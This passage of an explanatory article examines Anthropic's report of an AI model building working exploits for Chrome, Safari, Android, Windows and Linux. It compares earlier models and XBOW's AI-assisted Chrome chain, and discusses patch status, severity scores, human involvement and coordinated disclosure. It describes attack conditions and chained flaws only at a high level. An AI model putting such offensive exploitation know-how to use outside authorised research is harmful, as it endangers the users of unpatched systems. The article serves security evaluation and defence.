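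The condition also applies only to Anthropic's exploit, not to the flaw. The Go team stresses that the flaw is not specific to multipath TCP, and Red Hat, which makes one of the main versions of Linux for businesses, describes any reachable TCP service as a possible way in, according to Alum. Turning multipath TCP off would stop the exploit Anthropic demonstrated, but somebody might find another way to reach the flaw, which only a patched kernel removes. The Go team also considers turning the feature off program by program fragile, since an attacker needs only one forgotten listener.

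### What "patched" meant on Linux

The kernel's CVE team published its record of the flaw on 15 October, the date The Hacker News gives for the patch. Anthropic states that the kernel's developers had also added the fix to every older version they still maintain.

Few people install the kernel directly from its developers, however. They use a distribution, a version of Linux that a company or community packages with other software and keeps up to date. Each distribution has to put the fix into its own kernel package, and until it does, its users have nothing to install. The Hacker News checked the main distributions on 29 October:

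| Distribution | Fixed kernel on 29 October |
|---|---|
| Debian, SUSE, Oracle Linux, Amazon Linux | Yes, for at least some of their kernels |
| Ubuntu 22.04, 24.04, 26.04 and 26.10 | No, work in progress |
| Ubuntu 16.04, 18.04 and 20.04 | No, listed as vulnerable |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 | No, listed as affected |

Two days after the announcement, a company running Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, two of the most widely used server distributions, could still have been vulnerable even if it had installed every available update. Reports that all the flaws "are already patched" are true of the kernel project, but the patches had not all reached these users. According to Alum, Anthropic has not published the exploit, so an attacker would have had to build one.

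Even Ubuntu administrators who installed updates promptly could not patch their servers, because no fix existed yet. Until one did, the most useful precaution was to find the servers with multipath TCP listeners that outsiders could reach and deal with those first.

### Why a takeover is more severe than a crash

An attacker can use either exploit from anywhere on the internet, without having an account or getting anyone to click anything. The Windows flaw still has a lower severity score, 7.5 out of 10, than the Linux flaw, which the kernel's CVE team rated 9.8.

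The Windows score uses CVSS 3.1, an older version of the scoring system, and the Linux score fits the same formula. For flaws like these, the formula adds a score for ease of attack to a score for harm. Both flaws get the maximum for ease, about 3.9. The harm score depends on how badly a flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Windows flaw affects only availability, so it gets about 3.6 for harm and 7.5 in total. An equally easy attack that seriously affects all three gets about 5.9 for harm and 9.8 in total.

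The formula also explains much of a disagreement about the Linux flaw. The Hacker News found that Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE all rate it lower than the kernel team does, with scores between 5.9 and 8.1. Red Hat published both of those figures, one on its web page about the flaw and the other in its advisory file. For an attack over the network with no login and no click, CVSS 3.1 gives these scores:

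| | Serious harm to availability only | Serious harm to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to carry out | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Hard to carry out | 5.9 | 8.1 |

Red Hat's score of 8.1 fits a flaw that does full damage but is hard to exploit. Alum reports that this was Red Hat's reasoning, since an attacker has to win a race against the kernel, which Red Hat considers difficult. Red Hat's 5.9 is the score for an equally difficult attack that only crashes the machine, although a few other combinations of ratings give the same score.

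If Anthropic's exploit works as described, 5.9 is too low, because root gives an attacker power over all three. Choosing between 8.1 and 9.8 is harder, because the exploit proves that an attacker can win the race, but a skilled attacker may find this much more difficult than sending Windows a harmful request.

The scores understate how much longer the damage can last on Linux. Once an administrator patches a Windows server, the attacks stop working and the data is intact, except for any work the crashes interrupted. On Linux, an attacker with root can copy a customer database in the first hour and leave a backdoor. Patching the kernel doesn't remove the attacker or undo the theft, so the owner usually has to rebuild the server, change every password and key it held, and check the machines it could reach.

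A crash on one server can still do more harm than a takeover of another. If a hospital's appointment system goes down for a day, patients may miss treatment. A takeover of a test server with no private data and no access to other machines may take only an afternoon to fix. On the same machine, though, a takeover allows much more harm than a crash, because an attacker with root can also shut the server down.

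## What the five exploits share, and how much the model did alone

The table compares the five exploits, using the conditions and effects that The Hacker News lists for each.

| | Access the attacker needs | What the victim must do | Effect | Does the attacker's own program run? | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A web page | Open the page | Starts programs outside the browser's sandbox | Yes, with the user's access | Fixes in Chrome 156, but not which four flaws the exploit used |
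| Safari | A web page | Open the page | Reads data from other sites where the victim is signed in | Unclear | Fixes in iOS 26.5.2, but not which of them stopped the exploit |
| Android | The locked phone and a USB cable | Nothing | Copies photos and other data | Unclear | None |
| Windows | A network connection to a server that answers HTTP/3 requests | Nothing | Crashes the server | No | CVE-2026-33096, with no finder named |
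| Linux | A network connection to a server with a multipath TCP listener | Nothing | Gives full control of the server | Yes, as root | CVE-2026-98432, with an Anthropic researcher named in the fix |

None of the five exploits needs a password or an account on the target. Anthropic describes the attacks as needing "little to no user interaction", which matches the table, where two need the victim to open a page and three need no action from the victim. That phrase refers to victims, but is easy to confuse with "little human involvement", which Anthropic uses to describe how much its own researchers helped the model.

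At least three of the exploits, those for Chrome, Windows and Linux, rely on mistakes in how software handles memory. According to Punto Informatico, the model used the Linux flaw twice, first to learn how the memory was laid out and then to take control. The Chrome exploit has a similar structure but uses a separate flaw for each step.

Memory mistakes may be so prominent partly because they are easy to confirm. VentureBeat reported that the Frontier Red Team concentrated on them for that reason in an earlier project, which found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. A program that corrupts its own memory often crashes, and standard tools can detect the corruption automatically. It is much harder to check automatically whether a shop's website gives a discount to the wrong customer, because somebody has to know what the shop intended.

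### What "exploits for five platforms" hides

The model built exploits for five platforms, but only the Chrome and Linux exploits clearly ran a program of the attacker's choice.

Krčmář considers the model's ability to combine flaws the main point of the announcement, more than its ability to find them. The Chrome exploit is by far the clearest evidence of that ability, because it needed four flaws, used in turn. The Windows exploit used only one flaw, so it provides no evidence that the model can combine them.

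Linux is harder to classify. The exploit used a single flaw, but using it to get root access took considerably more work than causing a crash. Security NEXT's *Linuxカーネル、IPv4のTCP接続処理に深刻な脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists a crash, a leak of memory contents and memory corruption as possible results of the flaw. A less capable attacker might have managed only the crash, which would have matched the Windows result.

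The tests were also narrower than the phrase suggests, since the Chrome exploit ran on a Mac and the Android one on a Pixel 9. Linux patching was still incomplete in November, when Red Hat released its patch but Ubuntu's fixes for three long-term releases were still in testing, according to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026).

### How Anthropic ran the model

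Punto Informatico reports that the Frontier Red Team used a platform that ran many agents in parallel. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and deciding what to do next based on the results. Some agents read the code, others looked for ways to reach protected data, and others tried to get around the program's restrictions.

A large security team works in a similar way, but an AI company can start a hundred more agents far more easily than it can hire a hundred more specialists. The agents also need to be coordinated. If they all read the same well-known part of Chrome, they will keep reporting the same flaws and leave the rest of the code unexamined. Anyone who runs agents this way therefore needs a record of which parts of the code they have examined and how thoroughly.

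The agents are slower and make more mistakes on software without public source code. The model's reverse-engineering tools can turn a compiled program back into something closer to what the programmers wrote, but without the comments and most of the names.

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, runs its tests and checks its results, and a good one can make a large difference. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake, the pseudonymous maintainer of the reverse-engineering tool radare2, describes receiving 372 vulnerability reports from a scanner that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, using its Mythos model. The maintainer tested the reports and found no false alarms. pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which built the program, ran it and verified each finding.

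The radare2 scan used a different model, so it can't show how much the harness contributed to the October exploits. It does show that "the model did it" can leave out human work. Engineers may spend months building a harness before an agent starts, and a company could exclude that time when it counts human involvement. The earlier search for 500 flaws took much less preparation. According to VentureBeat, the team gave Claude standard tools and no custom harness.

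### What Anthropic says about human help

The exploits worked, but it is unclear how Anthropic's researchers and the model divided the work. Anthropic says the model needed only "initial prompting" and worked with "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that the company does not break down what a person did at each step.

Both phrases are vague. A prompt can be one sentence asking for a flaw in Chrome, or several pages that name a component, describe the kind of mistake to look for and explain how similar attacks worked. pancake believes that the prompt for the radare2 scan, written with the help of an OpenAI model, "helped a lot" in finding obscure flaws. "Little" intervention can still matter a great deal. An expert may need only ten seconds to redirect an agent that has spent a week on a hopeless idea.

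In April, Help Net Security made a stronger claim about an earlier model, reporting that Claude Mythos Preview had produced its FreeBSD exploit "without any human involvement after the initial prompt". "Little human involvement" allows for some help after that prompt. The difference in wording does not show that the newer model is less independent, because the October targets may have been harder or Anthropic may have chosen its words more carefully.

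Other descriptions give people the main role. Google credits Xinyang Ge, "assisted by Claude", and Anthropic introduced its firmware research in November with "Working with an internal research model, we found". This wording is weak evidence either way, because security credits traditionally go to the person who files the report, and companies often write "we" about work their software did.

Press accounts also differ on how much the model did alone. Punto Informatico says the model combines flaws autonomously, but adds that the researchers' contribution remains uncertain. Krčmář writes that AI can partly automate some tasks that used to require specialists, which is the safer description given the public evidence.

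A working exploit doesn't show how much the model did alone, because a heavily supervised model can produce one too. In April 2026 a researcher used an older Claude model to build a working exploit chain for an outdated version of Chromium. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that the model got stuck, lost track of its work and made guesses, and that an expert had to guide and repair what it did at nearly every stage.

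### Why the missing details matter

The public accounts do not say who chose the targets. Chrome contains millions of lines of code, and deciding where to look can be a large part of finding a flaw. Fortune (2026) reported that in a test by the security company AISLE, small, freely available models detected several of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted in its Mythos announcement. But AISLE's researchers gave the models only the sections of code they already knew contained the flaws. If Anthropic's staff pointed the research model at particular components in October, they did some of the hardest work themselves, and the result is much less impressive than if the model had the whole browser to search.

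The accounts also leave out what people did after the first prompt. Checking results alone can take up a lot of an expert's time. In April, the Anthropic researcher Carlini still had "several hundred crashes" in the Linux kernel to validate, and he did not want to send unchecked findings to the kernel's developers (InfoQ, 2026). "Little human involvement" might cover this checking or refer only to building the exploits. An attacker could skip much of the checking, since they don't need to write a careful report for the software's maker.

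The number of attempts and failures is also missing, and without it readers can't estimate what a working exploit costs. Suppose an AI model's attempts to exploit a flaw each cost $200. If one attempt in 5 succeeds, a working exploit costs about $1,000 on average. If one in 500 succeeds, it costs about $100,000. Many small criminal groups could spend $1,000, while $100,000 would be practical mainly for governments and well-funded gangs. In both cases the developer could truthfully announce that its model had built a working exploit.

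The success rate matters to a defender for a different reason. Suppose the program's maker runs the same model 20 times, at a cost of $4,000, and every attempt fails. The maker would like to conclude that the program is safe:

| Invented success rate | Chance that 20 attempts all miss the flaw | What the maker has learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | About 1% (0.8²⁰) | The program probably has no flaw that this model can exploit |
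| 1 in 500 | About 96% (0.998²⁰) | Almost nothing |

At the lower rate, the maker would need more than 2,200 attempts, costing roughly $450,000, to be as confident as it would be after 20 attempts at the higher rate. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the attempts are independent. A model may fail a hundred times for the same reason, and then further attempts add little.

Earlier results are little help in estimating the October success rate because they come from different models and tasks. Anthropic's published figures range from two successes in several hundred runs, when the older model attacked Firefox, to 83.1% on the first attempt, when Mythos Preview reproduced vulnerabilities and built proofs of concept. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports the second figure.

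Failures on other targets would be just as informative. Anthropic's five successes could be the best results from six targets or from sixty. A model that breaks five of six programs threatens nearly any software, but five of sixty may reflect luck or unusually weak components.

The "few seconds" in Punto Informatico's headline about Claude hacking Chrome, Safari and Android is how long the finished Chrome exploit took to run, not how long the model took to build it. "The past few months" doesn't measure the amount of work either, because many agents ran at once. A hundred agents do as much work in a day as one agent does in a hundred days, for about the same computing cost.

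The hours people spent matter most. An attacker with money can rent more computers, but few experts can build a browser exploit, and most would refuse to help a criminal. An exploit that took $100,000 of computing and an hour of an expert's time would therefore be more worrying in one respect than one that took $1,000 of computing and three months of that expert's time, because only the first would be within reach of a rich attacker with no such expert on the payroll.

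### What a fuller report would contain

Anthropic has published some of these details before, for its Firefox experiment. It said it gave Claude flaws it had already reported to Mozilla, ran the test several hundred times and spent about $4,000. To count as a success, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker would. Claude succeeded twice, which works out to about $2,000 per exploit, excluding staff time and the cost of finding the flaws.

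VentureBeat reported that, in the earlier search for 500 flaws, Claude removed duplicates and ranked its findings before any researcher looked at them, and that outside professionals later helped validate the flaws and write patches.

A similar report on the October exploits would list every program the team tried, including those where the model failed, and state who chose each one. For each target, it would give the number of attempts, the definition of success and the share of reported flaws that turned out to be false alarms. It would list computing costs and staff hours separately, and count the work of building the harness. It would also list every time a person stepped in after the first prompt, with a general description such as "suggested another component" or "repaired a broken test".

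Such a log could omit anything that would help someone rebuild an exploit. Anthropic may still have commercial reasons to keep its costs and the details of its harness private. In that case, it could let an outside group repeat one of the tests on an isolated, unpatched copy of the software and publish only how often the model succeeded and how much help it needed.

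## How the result compares with earlier models and other teams

Anthropic published many figures for its earlier models that are missing for the October model. These figures show that its models became far better at building exploits during 2026, and that most of the October results closely resemble results from April.

### February and March: many flaws, few exploits

Claude was improving at security work before 2026. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Claude's success rate on Cybench, a standard set of security exercises, had doubled in six months. By February, its success rate on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, had doubled in four months. Anthropic had noticed in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve nearly all of CyberGym.

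The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the 500 flaws in open-source software that Anthropic announced in February. Security teams often search for such flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 also read the code, much as a human researcher would. When fuzzing turned up nothing in GhostScript, a program that handles PDF files, the model searched the project's history and found an earlier security fix, then another place with the same mistake. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, either a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher confirmed each of the 500.

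Anthropic's researchers then had Opus 4.6 search Firefox for flaws for two weeks. It reported its first, a use-after-free, after twenty minutes. It scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the researchers sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. With the sandbox removed, it succeeded in exploiting Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. On 6 March it warned that the gap between the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them was unlikely to last "very long".

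### April: Mythos Preview builds the exploits

The gap had narrowed sharply by 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, it built working exploits 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained partial control of the program without completing the exploit.

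Both models worked from flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 that Opus 4.6 had already found, so the test measured only how well they could build exploits. It counted successful attempts rather than distinct flaws, so many of the 181 exploits may use the same few flaws. Anthropic doesn't give the exact number of attempts for either model, so a precise success rate can't be calculated, but Mythos Preview produced about ninety times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. Only a very unequal number of attempts could account for that gap without a difference in ability.

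Mythos Preview's Firefox test also had no sandbox. The test covers roughly the first stage of an attack like the October Chrome exploit, so a model could do very well on it without being able to reach the user's files.

In another test, the models had to find the flaws themselves. The test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data from outside. It graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

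| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took over ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took over none. It did so in only about one run in 700, and control of a program does not amount to control of the computer.

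In a third test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write exploits that would give an ordinary user root access. More than half of the attempts succeeded, and one of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This is weaker evidence than the OSS-Fuzz result because in a few cases the model referred to guides that other people had published for the same flaws.

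Mythos Preview also improved on its predecessor at finding flaws. pancake notes that Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, compared with the 22 vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6. The searches differed in size, so the ratio of these numbers is weak evidence of how the models compare.

Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

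### What October added

Four of the five October results resemble something that Anthropic had already reported in April:

| October | Closest result in April |
|---|---|
| Chrome: a web page starts programs outside the sandbox, using four flaws | A four-flaw exploit that escaped the sandboxes of an unnamed browser |
| Safari: a web page reads data from other sites | The same effect in an unnamed browser |
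| Android: files copied from a locked phone | A lock-screen bypass on an unnamed smartphone |
| Windows: a server crashes over the network | The OpenBSD crash, and a similar attack on an unnamed operating system |
| Linux: root over the network | Root over the network on FreeBSD, but not on Linux |

The research model's Linux exploit is the clearest advance. Six months earlier, in April, Mythos Preview had found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could reach over the network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the kernel's layers of defence. FreeBSD had been easier to exploit because the protections that normally stop attackers from using that kind of mistake did not cover the affected code.

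A better model is the most likely explanation, but the October exploit also used a different flaw, which may have been easier to exploit than those Mythos Preview had to work with. Without knowing the number of attempts, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

The Chrome exploit is a smaller advance than it appears, because Anthropic had already described a web page that could write directly to the operating system's kernel, which is deeper access than the October exploit gained. Anthropic's researchers helped with that earlier exploit by joining the model's browser exploit to others. They also worked with the model on the April exploit that read data from other sites. It would be real progress if the October model built its chain with less help, but "little human involvement" is too vague to show whether it did.

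For most of the other results, the main addition in October was evidence that outsiders can check. In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had exploited zero-days in every major browser and operating system when asked to. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld nearly all the product names. By October it could name five widely used products and say that fixes existed. This made the list of named targets much longer, although Anthropic had already claimed exploits for the same kinds of software. A month later Anthropic added the server firmware flaw to the list and named the open-source project that contained it, EDK II.

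Some of the October flaws might also be on the April list. The Windows flaw could be one of them, because Microsoft published its fix on 14 April, a week after Anthropic mentioned a denial-of-service attack on an unnamed system. But the dates also fit two separate flaws, and Anthropic credits the October exploits to the later research model.

The documents Anthropic withheld in April could show whether some of the October exploits are new. Anthropic published a hash of each document at the time, a short code that changes if even one letter of the document changes, so the company cannot swap in a different document later without anyone noticing. It promised to release the documents once the flaws were fixed. If the document for the phone or the denial-of-service attack describes the same flaw as in October, Anthropic already had that exploit in the spring, and the exploit is little evidence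 of progress since then.

### XBOW's Chrome chain

Two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, XBOW described an AI-assisted Chrome exploit chain that it had built between 2 and 7 August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The chain used three flaws, one each in V8, the code that decodes animated WebP images, and Crashpad, the part of Chrome that handles crashes. As in Anthropic's exploit, loading a web page was enough to start a program outside the sandbox.

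XBOW has been more open than Anthropic about how people and AI agents shared the work. Dolan-Gavitt explains that its researchers divided the job into narrower searches, such as one for a way out of V8's sandbox, and ran these in parallel rather than asking one agent to build the whole exploit. The agents read source code, tested ideas and wrote parts of the exploit. The researchers chose the targets, challenged the results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which flaws to combine. They also prepared backup routes so they would not have to start again if they lost one flaw.

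This took far less labour than usual. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that, before AI language models, a Chrome chain would have taken four people six to nine months, or 24 to 36 months of one person's work. XBOW's announcement describes a single researcher working with AI agents, but its technical account refers to "researchers", so it is unclear how many people were involved. Six days of work by one person would cut the labour by a factor of 120 to 180, and six days by four people would cut it by a factor of 30 to 45.

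The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution. XBOW's first Chrome submission took two months, so the team had recent practice when it began the second. The old norm is also an estimate by XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Computing added about $40,000 to the cost.

Google paid $250,000 for the chain, the first reward of that size under rules it introduced in April 2026. Jornal 24 Horas' *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026) reports that Google gives at most four such awards a year. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October Google quadrupled its base reward for a single memory-corruption flaw to $2,000. The chain earned 125 times as much, partly because a complete exploit is so useful to Google's engineers and partly because so few people can build one.

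The account of the award comes from XBOW. 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's announcement, says that Google's engineers reproduced the exploit, confirmed it and fixed the flaws. Jornal 24 Horas also says that Google confirmed the flaws, and links to Chrome's release notes from August. Release notes can confirm that flaws were real and that Google fixed them, but not that the work took six days or how much of it the agents did.

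If XBOW's account is right, its chain has had a stricter outside check than Anthropic's, because the browser's maker ran the whole exploit. Google has fixed the flaws behind Anthropic's chain too, but there is no public report of anyone outside Anthropic repeating the full attack.

### How many other teams can do this

XBOW built its Chrome chain with a pay-per-use model from another company, so doing this with AI did not require Anthropic's unreleased model. The skill may not require special training either. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Every leading AI company is working to improve its models in those areas.

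A third team had partial success even earlier. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain of five Chrome flaws that a group of security researchers built with several companies' models, including Gemini and Claude. The chain led from V8 to the process that handles graphics. The researchers started on it in April and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June. Including the discovery of the first flaw in March, the project took three months of part-time work. Two months later, XBOW finished its own chain in six days, but the teams, models and targets differed, so better AI probably explains only some of the difference in speed.

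All three teams already knew a great deal about security, so their results show that AI makes experts much faster, but not that it would let a beginner attack Chrome. The best evidence about beginners comes from Anthropic. It reported in April that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run code on another machine, and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic does not say how often this failed or which programs the engineers chose. The engineers also worked at the company that built the model and had specialist colleagues nearby.

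Finding flaws with AI is much more common than building exploit chains with it, and Google does it on a large scale in Chrome. Mehrotra (2026), in *Google’s AI is digging up Chrome bugs that humans missed for years*, reports that the company's system found a 13-year-old flaw and helped fix more than 1,000 security bugs in two updates. Seven of the high-severity flaws that Google credits to itself in the Chrome 156 notes have the same report date, 26 August, which may be a sign of the same work. One person could have filed a week's findings together, but an automated search is a more natural explanation.

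OpenAI has a comparable tool, Codex Security. The same notes credit it with finding a critical flaw in WebRTC, the part of Chrome used for video calls, and a high-severity flaw in V8. Google fixed the WebRTC flaw within five days of the report. Both credits include a username beside the tool's name, so a person was probably involved in each report.

These credits show that OpenAI's tool can at least occasionally match Claude at finding serious Chrome flaws, but they aren't evidence that it can exploit them. XBOW's chain is better evidence of how well an OpenAI model can exploit flaws when experts direct it.

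The open-source project radare2 has tried tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its maintainer, pancake, had early access to OpenAI's Daybreak and by early 2026 had fixed everything it found, months before the 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner. pancake concluded that Mythos "did find way more". That is impressive for a second search of the same code, but the comparison is uneven because Anthropic's scan used a later generation of tools.

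### Bugs that do not cause a crash

Most of these results involve memory errors, which tools can usually confirm. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 reports Anthropic sent to Mozilla described real bugs, although some were unrelated to security.

Logic bugs, such as the shop discount that goes to the wrong customer, are harder to check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) defines them as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Testers call an automatic check for mistakes an oracle. No single oracle works for all logic bugs because each program has its own rules.

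Mythos Preview had already found some logic bugs by April, including ways to log in to web applications without a password. Anthropic acknowledged then that it could check the model's reports of memory flaws almost perfectly, but not its reports of logic bugs.

For the December study, the Frontier Red Team tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, both known and new. The simplest methods worked best. This could help the ability spread, since other teams can more easily copy a method that needs little engineering. A small company might get much of the benefit by giving a capable model a plain instruction, without months of work on a harness.

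However, "best" means only better than the other three approaches, and the winner could still miss most of the bugs in a program or raise many false alarms. The study is also about finding logic bugs, and turning one into an attack is a separate step. That step can be easy, as when a website lets anyone change a customer's password, or it can require other flaws.

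## From bug report to installed fix

Finding a flaw protects people only once a fix is running on the affected machines. Someone must confirm the flaw, write a fix and deliver it, preferably before an attacker learns of the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to organise this work.

### The steps and the deadlines

The process has seven steps:

1. **Find.** A researcher or an AI model notices a possible flaw, often because a program crashes.
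2. **Confirm.** Someone reproduces the problem and works out whether an attacker could use it.
3. **Report.** The finder tells the software's maker privately.
4. **Fix.** Engineers change the code and check that the change breaks nothing else.
5. **Release.** The maker puts the fix into an update.
6. **Install.** Users and administrators install the update.
7. **Publish.** The finder makes the details public, so that other people can check their own systems and learn from the mistake.

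Finders often publish details of a flaw before everyone has installed the fix, and sometimes before a fix exists. They set deadlines because a maker could otherwise leave the flaw unrepaired for years without its customers knowing.

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the two time limits that Anthropic's policy had in October 2026, along with their replacements. Anthropic could disclose a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the software's maker, even if there was still no fix. This limit was seven days for flaws that attackers were already using. Once a patch was available, Anthropic would wait 45 days before sharing full technical details, so if the maker released a fix on day 60, full details could follow on day 105.

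Garrity argues in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the policy contradicts itself. Under one clause, Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, "whichever comes first". Under another, it would generally wait 45 days after the patch. The clauses are compatible if the first covers a basic notice, such as which product has a flaw and how serious it is, and the second covers a full technical explanation. But the policy does not specify which details belong in each.

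### One Chrome flaw, from 8 October to 20 October

Xinyang Ge found CVE-2026-113271, the critical accessibility flaw, with Claude's help and reported it on 8 October. Google included the fix in Chrome 156 on 20 October, 12 days into the 90-day period, which would have run until 6 January 2027.

Google planned to roll out the release over "the coming days/weeks", and a browser usually has to restart before it can use a downloaded update. When Anthropic published its post on the five exploits on 27 October, a week into the rollout, some people were probably still running the previous version without the fix.

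Google restricts access to bug reports, but anyone who can read the code can still see the fix, because the release notes link to a list of the changes in Chrome 156.

This flaw was probably not part of the Chrome exploit, because The Hacker News does not name Accessibility among the components involved. But the fix for the exploit arrived in the same release, so the timing still matters for it.

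### Was the October post early?

The interval between fix and announcement differed greatly among the five exploits:

| Exploit | Fix released | Days before Anthropic's post |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 14 April | 196 |
| Safari | 29 June | 120 |
| Linux | 15 October | 12 |
| Chrome | 20 October | 7 |
| Android | No public date | Unknown |

The 45 days had long passed for Windows and Safari. They would have ended on 29 November for Linux and 4 December for Chrome.

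Anthropic may still have followed its policy, which said only that full technical details should "generally" wait. The Hacker News describes the Chrome exploit by component and type of flaw, and Alum reports that Anthropic had not published the Linux exploit. That level of disclosure fits the policy if "full" means enough detail to rebuild the attack. The current version of Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows a shorter wait if the details are already public through other channels. Anthropic changed only the time limits in November, so the same exception presumably applied in October. The fixes for both Linux and Chrome were already in public source code.

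The timing of Anthropic's post is easier to defend for Chrome than for Linux. The post drew attention to a few components in a Chrome release with 353 security fixes, which could save an attacker some searching. Most copies of Chrome update themselves, though, so the period of extra risk was short. Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fixed kernels when Anthropic published. Attackers could learn from the post which network feature to look at, and administrators could use the same information to check their own servers. But the policy allows a longer wait when patches are unusually hard to deploy or the flaw affects an unusually large number of systems, and Linux fits that description well.

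Software makers cannot veto publication under the policy. They can ask for a 14-day extension if they are making progress towards a fix, but otherwise the deadline applies. The credits from Apple and Google do not show that either company agreed to a publication date. Consent matters more at the start of the process. The policy covers open-source software, which anyone may examine, and closed-source software, such as Windows, that Anthropic has "appropriate authorization" to study. Authorisation need not mean a signed agreement with Microsoft, because many companies publish rules that give researchers standing permission to test their products.

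### 38,000 candidates and 629 patches

Most flaws Anthropic's models find are at a much earlier stage than the five in the October post. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that about six months of scanning had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000.

By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 candidates, of which reviewers had checked only 6,376, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. In about a month, the models had added roughly 9,000 candidates, while reviewers had got through a few hundred.

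Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has checked yet. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also prioritizes the most serious findings for review, so the unreviewed ones may well contain more false alarms.

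Later steps are slow too. In a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for 22 May, which allow a comparison:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

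The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of unpatched flaws tripled, because Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day over this period and maintainers released about three patches a day. These rates are approximate, since Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November. Some of the unpatched flaws had been reported very recently, and maintainers may have judged others not worth fixing.

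The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

### Why people are now the limit

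More computing power makes it possible to run more agents, but it doesn't increase the number of experienced reviewers. The models have also improved quickly. Anthropic says language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

Claude was already producing findings faster than people could check them when it searched Firefox earlier in the year. One researcher confirmed the first flaw and passed it to two colleagues, who confirmed it again. Anthropic says that by the time they had filed the report, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one.

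Sending findings in bulk leaves the checking to the maintainers. They must decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, whether somebody has already reported the bug, and how urgent it is, none of which a crash alone shows. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a project used by thousands of companies may have only one or two.

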